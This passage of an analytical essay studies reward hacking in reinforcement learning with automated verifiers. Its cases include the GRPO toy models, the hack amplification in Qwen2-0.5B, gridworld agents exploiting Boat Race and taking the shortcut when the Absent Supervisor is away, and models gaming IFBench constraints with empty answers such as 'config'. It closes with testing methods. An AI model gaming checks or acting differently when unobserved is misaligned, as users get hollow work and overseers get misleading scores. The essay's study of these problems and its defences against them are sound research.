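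But the vacuous passes also form a block, and that block succeeds more often. Huang and colleagues call a set of outputs whose probabilities rise and fall together a strategy. They prove, under assumptions about step size and answer length, that GRPO and two of its variants push nearly all the probability onto one strategy. They also show that a fixed KL penalty can't always prevent this, because the best strategy takes over once its lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty's coefficient, β. If "write about one dog" and "write about several dogs" are two strategies, the first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns an average of c, the conditional compliance. With c held at 0.25 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favor of singular sentences by exp(7.5), or about 1,800.

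Of course, c doesn't have to stay at 0.25, since the agent may learn the rule while it is still using plurals. It is a race, and the toy language is simple enough to show who wins. Let one adjustable number, u, set the trigger rate a, and another, v, set the conditional compliance c, each through the usual S-shaped function: a = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and c = 1/(1 + exp(−v)). The score is J = 1 − a(1 − c), as before. Following its gradient gives

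du/dt = −a(1 − a)(1 − c),

dv/dt = ac(1 − c).

The trigger rate always falls and compliance always rises. But the pressure to drop plurals is proportional to 1 − c, the failure rate, while the pressure to get them right is proportional to a, the trigger rate. An agent that is bad at the rule abandons it quickly, and the less it uses the rule, the less it learns. Adding up the rates also shows that

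u + exp(u) + v − exp(−v)

never changes, which fixes c for every value of a along the way. Here is where two agents stand when they reach a score of 98.5%.

| | Trigger rate | Conditional compliance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, start | 70% | 2.9% | 32% |
| First agent, later | 1.6% | 3.6% | 98.5% |
| Second agent, start | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| Second agent, later | 27% | 94.5% | 98.5% |

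The first agent begins with the same 30%, 2% and 68% as in the KL example. Its score rises by 66 points and its compliance by less than one. The second agent differs only in starting with half its plurals right, and it learns the rule fairly well. So reinforcement learning can teach a rule through this verifier, but mainly to an agent that already follows the rule much of the time.

In theory the first agent would eventually learn the rule, because v keeps rising. Its compliance would reach 50% when its trigger rate had fallen to about three in a quadrillion. At that rate, an agent that learns from sampled outputs would never write a sentence that triggers the rule.

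An agent may also be unable to follow the rule. Dymetman trained a tiny model that writes strings of three tokens, each a 0, 1 or 2, with a verifier that requires the last token to match the first. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. These strings satisfy the verifier, but a model can produce them by repeatedly copying the previous token. Six of the nine valid strings almost disappeared, although the KL optimum would have given them about half the probability. A second model that could use both earlier tokens also collapsed under a weak penalty, so gradient ascent may not reach the KL optimum even when the model can represent it.

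### The growth of accepted errors

Moya and colleagues derive a condition that holds for any smooth policy, however its parameters are shared. They study accepted errors, or hacks, rather than vacuous passes. Every response is correct (G), a hack (H) or rejected (N), and q is the hacked share. For each group S, let s_S be the gradient of the log of its total probability. It points in the direction, among all possible changes to the parameters, that raises the group's probability fastest. Under exact gradient ascent on the verifier's reward, the log of the ratio of hacks to correct responses changes at the rate

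J(1 − J) [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ].

The hacked share grows whenever the bracket is positive, provided that all three groups have some probability. This is their Proposition 3.2.

The second term in the bracket, hack bias, is never negative. It is proportional to the hacked share because hacks make up that share of the responses the verifier rewards. So hacks that are already common tend to become more common. The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive if the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. If it is negative and large enough, the hacked share shrinks, and an imperfect verifier does no lasting damage. The condition describes one moment in training, and both terms can change as the policy changes.

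The number of correct answers can rise even as hacks make up a growing share of accepted outputs, because the verifier may be accepting more outputs overall. It falls only when the shift toward hacks outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

Moya and colleagues tested this in a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem in which the policy sees a prompt and picks a response from a list. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 rejected responses. Every run began with two-thirds of the probability on accepted responses. The policy chose among responses using their numerical features, which set the initial leakage to −1 and the initial hack bias to 4q.

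| Hacked share at the start | Bracket at the start | What happened to correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | rose along with reward |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | rose, then fell while reward kept rising |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | fell throughout |

A small neural network that learned its own features showed the same pattern. The rejected responses also mattered. With the hacked share fixed at 0.3, Moya and colleagues changed only the rejected responses' features. Correctness and reward rose together when leakage started at −3, but correctness began to fall almost immediately when it started at +1. Correctness can therefore rise in one agent and fall in another even when both start with the same proportions of correct answers, hacks and failures and face the same verifier.

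Moya and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, the task of replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a table in the prompt, and writing out the resulting 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair but a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint would pass with a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples of correct work, of copying the hint and of answers with a wrong ending. They then ran plain GRPO for 20 rounds, with 16 responses per round and no KL penalty.

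Training on the verifier's reward raised acceptance on test prompts from 69.5% to 99.4% and lowered correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five repetitions, and in five more that started from a different mixture of examples. The same starting model reached high correctness when a correction based on audited answers was added to the training, so it was able to learn the task.

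But Moya and colleagues had planted the hack by putting the hint in every prompt and teaching the model to copy it. At the start of GRPO, more than half of the model's accepted answers were already hacks. The run therefore shows how fast training can amplify a hack that a model already uses, but not how often a model would find one unaided.

A KL penalty might have helped, but only a strong one. Moya and colleagues show that under exact gradient ascent from the starting policy, the penalty limits the change in the probability of hacks to √((1 − J₀)/(2β)), where J₀ is the starting acceptance. With J₀ = 0.695 and β = 0.01, this bound is 3.9. No probability can change by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing unless β is above about 0.15. The penalty also limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction.

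None of this was about vacuous passes, but the same algebra should cover them. That is an inference, not something Moya and colleagues claim. Their derivation needs two separate groups of outputs that the verifier always accepts, and it never uses the fact that one group is wrong. One can therefore put vacuous passes in place of hacks and applied passes in place of correct responses. For the agent with the two adjustable numbers, the growth condition then reduces to

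1 − a > c(1 − c).

The right-hand side is at most 1/4, so once more than a quarter of that agent's outputs avoid the trigger, vacuous passes make up a growing share of what the verifier accepts, regardless of the agent's compliance. Real networks will have different thresholds, and no bandit or language-model run of this kind has tested the vacuous version.

### Outputs the agent never samples

The derivations so far assume exact gradients, in which every possible output has some influence, however rare it is. Real training uses only the outputs that the agent produces. When the first agent in the race above scores 98.5%, it writes a correct plural sentence about once in 1,800 attempts. A run of only 320 responses, like the one on Qwen2-0.5B, would most likely contain no such sentence.

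GRPO compares answers only within a group. If all of them receive the same reward, none is above average and the group has no effect on the policy. At a score of 98.5%, about 89% of groups of eight contain no rejected answer. Most of the remaining groups contain exactly one. For the first agent, such a group usually has seven accepted singular sentences and one rejected plural, so the update makes plurals even rarer.

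In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) report a related kind of lock-in in language models they trained to play small grid games. The games come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 test suite in which the agent receives one reward while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to do laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all four settled on stepping back and forth. The two largest reached a reward of about 22 with a hidden score near zero.

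A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps when Çağatan and Zhao tested it without training it on the game. Its reward was about 24 and its hidden score about 48, so laps earned hardly more reward than stepping back and forth. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the smaller models never sampled a full lap during training. These models were competent enough to find the nearest reward immediately, and GRPO reinforced what they found before they tried anything else.

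In a second game, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Here, as in Shen's tasks, the reward favors the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away, and the models learned to take it. At 14 billion parameters, the reward reached about 40 and the hidden score about 25.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried several remedies. In Absent Supervisor, neither a variant of GRPO that assigns credit to individual steps nor a longer record of the agent's recent moves changed the outcome. Prompting the model to question the obvious move only delayed that outcome. Across the games, a small bonus for randomness changed nothing, and one ten times as large reduced the model's output to gibberish. Such a bonus varies the choice of individual tokens, but finding a lap takes a long series of moves in the same direction.

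The lock-in did not always happen. In a game about coping with a changed layout, where the visible reward and the hidden score were the same, training worked at every model size. In another game, most models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they lost less reward in a short episode than in a long, aimless one. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs found the real goal instead and scored close to the maximum.

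## What happens when language models are rewarded for meeting written constraints?

Moya and colleagues had to plant a hack in their language model before training could amplify it, but a model rewarded for meeting constraints written into the prompt can develop one without that step. Suppose a user asks what a piece of code does and adds that no word may appear more than five times. The verifier counts words but doesn't check whether the answer explains the code. One model trained on such rewards answered a similar request with the single word "config", and it passed.

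### IFEval and IFBench

Two public benchmarks set the pattern for this kind of checking. One is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It uses 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of them. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample answer passes with about ten words that give a name, a place and a year.

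IFEval reports a strict score and a loose score. For the strict score, the program checks the response exactly as written, so a required closing phrase can count as missing if the model puts it in bold. For the loose score, it checks eight versions of the response, with different combinations of the formatting marks, first line and last line removed, and accepts the response if any version passes. Zhou and colleagues note that this accepts some wrong responses. For example, an answer that exceeds its word limit may pass once the program deletes its first line.

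*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models could also follow constraints they were not trained on. It has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. Most prompts take a request from a real chatbot conversation and add a constraint, such as including exactly five numbers, ending every sentence with an emoji, or writing two statements for every question. As in IFEval, the program checks only the constraint.

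IFBench scores matter commercially. According to Ai2 (2026), which released the benchmark, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis includes it in its Intelligence Index. In May 2026 Grok 4.20 led IFBench with 82.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. The score measures only whether a response meets the constraint, not whether it fulfills the request that came with it, so a customer might wrongly conclude from this gap that Grok was much better at doing what users ask.

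### Full marks for thin answers

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured constraint satisfaction and response quality separately. They gave IFBench prompts to frontier models and used the benchmark's loose score for constraint satisfaction. For quality, they had three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate each response from 1 to 10 as an answer to the request alone.

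Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. When Yoon and colleagues removed the constraints, every model in the comparison answered well, so the difference wasn't due to weaker models. With the constraints back, quality fell for all of them, and it fell most for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker gave this reply full credit, but it scored 2.00 for quality. The model's answer to the same request without the constraint scored 9.33 for quality.

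Frontier models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that verifier rewards cause thin answers. Showing that requires training a model on those rewards and comparing it with the same model before the training.

### Before and after training

Yoon and colleagues trained language models with rewards for meeting written constraints, using five configurations. Four used Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. The fifth used an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints the response met. They trained with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

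On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, and average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every configuration.

One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, the model defined all four but left out the "!?!?". After training, it wrote "!?!?" and the name of each form, with no definitions. The checker failed the first answer and passed the second, but the quality rating fell from 5 to 1.

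This was typical of cases where training turned a fail on the checker into a pass. Quality fell by 2.05 points on average in those cases, and by 1.26 points even where the model passed both before and after training.

The largest losses came with constraints on word choice, on which the original models did worst. Training improved compliance with these constraints the most, and answers became much shorter. Across all of IFBench, the average response from the smallest model without written reasoning shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

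Pyatkin and colleagues had found the same tradeoff in 2025. After they trained a Tülu 3 model to meet written constraints, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6. But the model became worse at answering ordinary requests with no added constraints. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language-model judge compares answers to such requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its grade-school mathematics score fell only slightly, from 84.3 to 83.2.

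A long response can still have little content. Pyatkin and colleagues show an example in which the prompt posed a problem about the best price for potted flowers and required at least 972 words, several highlighted sections and certain keywords, including "interview" at least five times. The response consisted of the keywords repeated in bold and never mentioned flowers.

### The Olmo 3 models

Both of those experiments used training runs designed to study constraints, whereas *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of released models and reports their scores before and after reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Yoon and colleagues compared three DPO models with their successors trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In all three pairs, the successor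 satisfied more IFBench constraints but gave worse answers.

The scores in *Olmo 3* itself are a little less uniform.

| Model | IFBench before and after RL | AlpacaEval 2 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Think 32B | 34.4 → 47.6 | 78.6 → 74.2 |
| Think 32B, longer run | 34.4 → 68.1 | 78.6 → 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

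AlpacaEval scores typically vary by about 1.2 points between runs, so the small rise for Think 7B may be noise. The difference between the two Think 32B rows is harder to attribute to noise. Both rows come from the same run, the first after 750 steps and the second after 2,300. The extra steps raised the IFBench score by 20 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 5, while most other scores held steady or improved.

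These pairs can't isolate the effect of the constraint checker, though. Fewer than a third of the prompts in Olmo's reinforcement learning had constraints. The rest covered mathematics, code and general chat, and a language-model judge scored the chat answers for quality. Those scores should have kept quality from falling, and a separate experiment suggests that they did. When the Olmo team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on IFEval constraints alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. Training on the full mixture produced a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high.

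### Why a thin answer is easier to pass

These checkers don't give extra reward for short answers, just as the grammar checker in the toy language gives none for singular nouns. But a longer answer has more chances to break a constraint. If a model has an independent 10% chance of omitting the required emoji from each sentence, a one-sentence answer passes 90% of the time and a ten-sentence answer passes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time.

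Let f be the share of responses that answer the request fully, s the rate at which these pass, and t the rate at which thin responses pass. The score is

J = (1 − f)t + fs.

If t is greater than s, the model can raise its score by answering fewer requests properly. With t = 1, this becomes the formula for the toy language, with full answers in place of plural sentences. This would also explain why hard constraints do the most damage, since a constraint that is hard to meet in a full answer lowers s and widens the gap between t and s.

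DeepSeek's answer failed in a different way from the all-singular agent, however. The agent never applies the agreement rule, and each of its sentences is correct. DeepSeek's answer did apply the rule it was given. "Include exactly five numbers" has no trigger that a model can avoid, because a response without numbers fails. But the answer lacked the explanation the user wanted, and the checker accepted it because it didn't look for one. Anyone who read the answer next to the request would have noticed the error.

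Some constraints can be met almost vacuously. One IFBench rule requires each sentence to have a set number of words more than the one before, and another forbids consecutive words that start with the same letter. As worded, a one-sentence response meets the first rule and a one-word response meets the second, because there is nothing to compare.

The one-word answer "Config" is the nearest case in the experiments. The ban on using a word more than five times can't affect an answer until some word has appeared five times, which is impossible in a one-word answer. The original model's answer to the same prompt was a sound 42-word explanation in which no word appeared five times either. Both answers passed without the limit coming into play, but only the longer one explained the code. The harm here comes from dropping content to avoid triggering the limit, since leaving it untriggered is harmless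 by itself.

### Judges, cramped constraints and other explanations

The quality scores come from language models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested such judges in several languages and found that on average they favored longer answers more than human annotators did. When the annotators called two answers equal and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. Since training on constraints shortens answers, some of the measured drop in quality may reflect the judges' preference for length.

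Brevity is unlikely to explain most of the low ratings. In one variation by Yoon and colleagues, which rewarded predictable text, answers more than tripled in length and received even lower ratings than the short ones. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) also found that trivial constraints reduced the content of answers. They gave 40 requests to seven instruction-tuned models, with and without rules such as "no commas". A language-model judge rated the constrained answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which answers were constrained, found similar losses in the three models they examined. In another test, the constrained answers retained only about half of the factual claims in the unconstrained ones.

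The same study found that scoring answers one at a time, as Yoon and colleagues mostly did, can hide a loss. The same judge measured a drop of 3.5% when it saw single answers and 23% when it saw pairs side by side.

A second objection is that some constraints leave little room for a good answer. One in IFBench requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Another tells the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and not to answer it. A response that does this perfectly looks terrible to a judge who sees only the request. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand to avoid conflicts between the request and the constraint, but a constraint can make an answer worse even when the model can satisfy both.

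This probably explains some of the gap between answers with and without a constraint. It can't explain the 1.26 points that models lost on prompts they had already passed, because the original model had met the same constraint on those prompts with a better answer.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that language models can write fuller answers under a constraint than they do when the constraint comes with the request. They let each model answer freely, then asked it to rewrite the answer without commas or without the word "the". The rewrites by Llama and Mistral models kept 96% and 91% of the original length, compared with about half when the models saw the constraint from the start. For a Qwen model, the figure rose from 13% to 59%.

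That finding also weakens part of the case against verifier rewards. The thin answers in this study came from general instruction-tuned models, including some whose makers don't disclose how they were trained. Base models, without instruction tuning, showed no consistent drop. The drop that Yoon and colleagues measured in frontier models could therefore come from instruction tuning in general, so the evidence against the verifier rests on the comparisons of models before and after training.

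In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that adding constraints can make a model fail problems it had solved before, even when its earlier solutions met those constraints. They took problems in mathematics, question answering and coding that a model had solved, turned features of its solutions into constraints, and asked again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% on average, while GLM-Z1-32B solved only 38.2% of the coding problems it had solved before. Some of the decline comes from asking again with a longer prompt. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B again solved 86.5% of the problems with the constraints, and 92.7% with a paraphrase of similar length that added no constraints.

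In a preliminary comparison of training methods, Qi and colleagues found signs that reinforcement learning may make models more robust to this interference. If so, the problem is what the reward leaves out, not reinforcement learning itself.

### Putting the request back into the reward

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what is missing. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the response. Then

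p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every response, so the most probable response is the one that maximizes

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The first term measures whether the response meets the constraint, which the verifier checks. The second measures how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraint, and the verifier's reward has no corresponding term. "Config" scores perfectly on the first term and terribly on the second.

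The missing second term compares a response with the original model's responses to the request alone. A KL penalty doesn't replace it because the penalty compares the trained model with the original model's responses to the request and constraint together, and those responses may already lack substance.

To fix this, Yoon and colleagues tried rewarding that likelihood directly in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Any response that met at least one constraint earned a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the average log probability per token under the original model, given only the request. Average ℓ rose from −1.50 to −0.68, as intended, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 and the responses filled up with repeated phrases.

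Repetition raises ℓ because ℓ is an average. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model assigns a high probability to its appearing again, so each further copy adds tokens with log probabilities near zero. If a response has 100 ordinary tokens at −1.5 each, adding 300 repeated tokens at −0.1 each raises the average to −0.45 without adding any information. In the actual run, average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177.

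Their own method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with the constraint and one to the request alone. CALIF then computes ℓ for each response given only the request. The first value, ℓ₀, is the lower bound and the second, ℓ₁, is the upper bound.

| Likelihood of the new response | Reward |
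|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | share of constraints met |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if it meets any |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

If ℓ₀ happens to exceed ℓ₁, no response gets the bonus, and the reward is still zero above ℓ₁.

When all eight responses in a GRPO group meet every constraint, the plain verifier would score them equally. A bonus of 0.1 can then determine the update, even though it is small next to a reward of up to 1, because responses that look more like answers to the request score higher.

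The results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model show what each bound does.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
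| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, even a very unlikely response can get the bonus, and the model goes back to thin answers. Likelihood and length gradually rise if the upper bound is removed, and quality falls.

A stronger KL penalty did much worse. When Yoon and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.05 with the plain verifier, quality recovered to 3.98, but almost all the gain in constraint satisfaction disappeared, leaving it at 23.00%, less than a point above where it started. In theory, a penalty of this size needn't erase the gain. At the KL optimum, a β of 0.05 would multiply the odds of a response that meets every constraint, relative to one that meets none, by exp(20), or nearly 500 million. Either the run stopped far short of that optimum, or what the model learned from its training constraints didn't carry over to those in IFBench.

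Across all five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, and quality rose slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. On prompts where the response went from failing to passing, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 with the plain verifier. These two figures cover different prompts, since CALIF produced fewer passes, perhaps on easier prompts. On three other benchmarks, which also grade content, the CALIF models beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the models trained on the verifier alone did so in 14.

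CALIF therefore preserves quality but loses more than half the gain in constraint satisfaction, which rises 7.7 points instead of 18. Pyatkin and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with a different fix. When they added a reward model that scored the quality of each passing response, AlpacaEval recovered from 21.3 to 31.6, but IFBench fell from 44.6 to 30. A good part of the original improvement therefore probably came from answers that passed because they contained so little.

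CALIF needs no extra model during training, an advantage over both that approach and IFDecorator, which has a language model check the intent of the instruction. However, CALIF relies on the original model answering plain requests well, because the upper bound comes from one of those answers.

### A target of twenty characters

A much smaller experiment shows that a written constraint can ruin a model's answers even when the model never meets it. The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* gives the complete code, about 20 lines. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was

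−|20 − length|,

where length is the number of characters in the response. It is 0 for a response of exactly 20 characters and falls by 1 for every character above or below. Nothing in it depends on the post.

Before training had covered 1% of the data, every response was a 256-character string of random numbers. Such a response scores −236, which is far below the maximum but better than the model's earlier scores, and the model stopped improving there.

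The likely reason is that a second limit cut off each response at 256 tokens. English text has roughly four characters per token, so a response that ran to the limit would have had about 1,000 characters and a reward near −1,000. Digits take about one token each, so filling the 256 tokens with digits cuts the number of characters by about three-quarters. The model could therefore get a much higher reward without learning to stop early.

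Once all eight responses in a group were 256 characters long, their rewards were equal, so GRPO had nothing left to reinforce. Only the KL penalty still acted on the model, and the KL divergence fell to about 0.05 while the responses stayed useless. A long run of digits is probably easy for the original model to continue too, in which case the penalty for it would be small.

The post suggests using a larger model, a better prompt, a stronger KL penalty, a lower token limit (which would make 20 characters easier to reach), or a judge that penalizes incoherent text. Only the judge would change what the reward measures. With the other changes, a model could still earn the maximum reward by writing 20 random digits.

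## How can a tester tell whether the rule was ever exercised?

A judge that read each answer would reject twenty random digits but pass everything the all-singular agent writes. To catch that agent, a tester has to write down what triggers the rule, count how often it occurs, and report compliance for those cases alone. If there are too few, the tester creates more by choosing prompts or starting states in which the agent can't avoid the rule.

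### Counting the trigger

In the toy language, the trigger counter is a second small program that looks for plural nouns. It shouldn't share code with the checker. If both recognized plurals only by a final "s", the counter would count "the children runs" as untriggered, and both programs would miss the mistake.

Some rules have less obvious triggers. For the ban on using any word more than five times, a tester can count how often a word reaches its fifth use. Counting triggers doesn't help with "include exactly five numbers", because that rule always applies.

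Very few test runs may exercise a rule. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a simulated automatic transmission with a tool that searches for inputs that break a requirement. One requirement was that a car that shifts into first gear must stay there for 2.5 seconds. In 1,994 of 2,000 test runs, the car never shifted into first gear in the period that the requirement covered. The figures for two other requirements were 1,989 and 1,996. An engineer who knew only that 2,000 runs had produced no violation would have been far more confident in the transmission than six relevant runs can justify.

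A trigger count can also serve as an alarm. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs that run unattended, along with checks to detect failures. One program played Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers. It checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. A change to the game then made the divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check was not triggered again, and no alarm sounded while rescues fell to zero.

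Cao and colleagues compared alarm rules on 168 Seaquest failures. A rule that flagged an unusual number of failed checks missed 61% of them. When the rule also flagged an unusual number of passed checks, it missed 15%, and false alarms rose only from 3% to 4%. They chose these settings on the same data. On other programs, the improved rule missed 11% to 20% of failures in those written by the Codex agent, but 48% in those written by six other models.

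During training, a tester can do the equivalent by plotting the trigger rate next to the score. In the example where dropping plurals competes with learning them, the first agent's score would have risen while its trigger rate fell sharply.

### Compliance where the rule applies

The tester then reports two numbers instead of one. For the agent with 20 plural sentences in 1,000, a trigger rate of 2% and a conditional compliance of 25% replace the score of 98.5%.

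One language-model benchmark already scores conditional rules in this way. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected 707 long instructions based on real AI applications. Some of the constraints in them are conditional, such as formatting rules that apply only if the answer uses a certain markup. The evaluation first establishes whether the condition holds and leaves out the constraint if it doesn't. GPT-4o followed 35.1% of the conditional constraints that applied, compared with 58.0% of the constraints stated without a condition. All 15 models did worse on the conditional ones. (These models are old now, and the two groups contain different rules, so the condition itself may not explain the whole gap.)

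If half of GPT-4o's conditional constraints had not applied and the benchmark had counted those as passes, the pass rate would have been 67.6% instead of 35.1%, and conditional constraints would have looked easier than the others.

Conditional compliance doesn't always show whether an agent has learned the rule. *BMMS* (2026), a method for measuring whether models comply with written policies, points out that a model can avoid every violation by politely refusing everything. Leaving out the untriggered cases would give that model no score, which is better than a score of 100%, but the tester still wouldn't know what the model would do if it stopped refusing. An agent can also get perfect conditional compliance without refusing, by using plural subjects only when the noun is "dogs", the one plural it has mastered.

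### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the rule applies in n cases and the agent follows it every time. If its true violation rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

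p ≈ 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons reporting operations without complications use this rule when n is above 30. For smaller n, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The n in this formula counts only triggered cases, so a low trigger rate makes the test expensive.

| Upper limit on violations where the rule applies | Triggered cases needed, all compliant | Outputs needed at a trigger rate of 50% | Outputs needed at a trigger rate of 2% |
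|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 60 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 60 | 120 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 15,000 |

The last two columns are averages, so about half the time, 1,500 outputs will contain fewer than 30 triggered cases. The tester should keep sampling until there are 30.

Violations can occur only in the 2% of outputs that trigger the rule. Applying the rule of three to all 1,500 outputs gives a violation rate of at most 3/1,500, or 0.2%. That limit is correct for outputs overall, but dividing it by 2% gives the same 10% limit as before for outputs that trigger the rule. If none of the 1,500 outputs contained a plural noun, the rule of three would put the trigger rate below 0.2%, but the test would provide no evidence about compliance.

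Showing that an agent hasn't learned a rule often takes fewer cases than showing that it has. If the agent gets the verb right in 5 of 20 sentences with plural subjects, the 95% interval for compliance runs from 9% to 49%, which rules out an agent that usually gets agreement right.

The arithmetic assumes that someone judges the cases correctly. If the checker misses violations, "no violations in 30 cases" may be false. But a person can read 30 sentences carefully, which nobody will do with 1,500. The limit also applies only to the mixture of cases that the agent produces, so thirty correct copies of "the dogs bark" show only that the agent handles that sentence.

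### Sorted lists in QuickCheck

Software testers met the same difficulty decades ago. Claessen and Hughes (2000) presented QuickCheck, a tool that tests Haskell programs on random inputs. The programmer states a law that the program should obey, and the tool tries it on 100 inputs. If the law has a precondition, QuickCheck discards each input that doesn't meet it and draws another, up to 1,000 candidates in all. Discarded inputs don't count as passes. If the tool reaches that limit before finishing 100 tests, it prints a message such as "Arguments exhausted after 64 tests", and the programmer has to decide whether 64 is enough.

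Claessen and Hughes give the example of a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. The law is that if the list is in order before the insertion, it's still in order afterward. The function passed 100 tests, and the list started in order in every one. But when they had the testing tool label the tests, 43% used an empty list. In another run, they had the tool record the length of each list.

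| Length of the list | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

Only 19 of the 100 tests inserted a number into a list with more than one element, and it's easy to write a faulty insertion function that works on all shorter lists. The seven tests on lists of three or more elements can't rule out a failure rate of 35% on such lists.

Discarding the unsorted lists causes this imbalance because it removes most of the long ones. Every list with zero or one element is sorted, but only half of random two-element lists and about one in six three-element lists are. Counting triggered cases doesn't reveal this, so a tester should also group those cases by kind and look for missing kinds. In the toy language, that means checking which plural nouns occurred and whether any lacked a final "s".

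Claessen and Hughes recommend replacing the precondition with a generator that builds only sorted lists. All 100 tests then meet the condition, and the programmer controls how long the lists are.

### Forcing the trigger

QuickCheck can generate sorted lists itself because the precondition concerns the input. But in the toy language the agent chooses the nouns, so a tester who wants plurals has to constrain the agent.

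A tester can make the trigger occur by supplying the words "The dogs" and letting the agent continue. This is safer than asking for a sentence about several dogs, since an agent that avoids plurals could reply "the pack barks". For an agent that moves through a world, the tester can start a run in a state where the trigger has already occurred, such as the "act" square in FrozenLake. Dokhanchi and colleagues similarly advise starting the transmission tests from cases in which the condition holds. Thirty forced prompts yield thirty triggered cases, which would otherwise take 1,500 outputs at a trigger rate of 2%.

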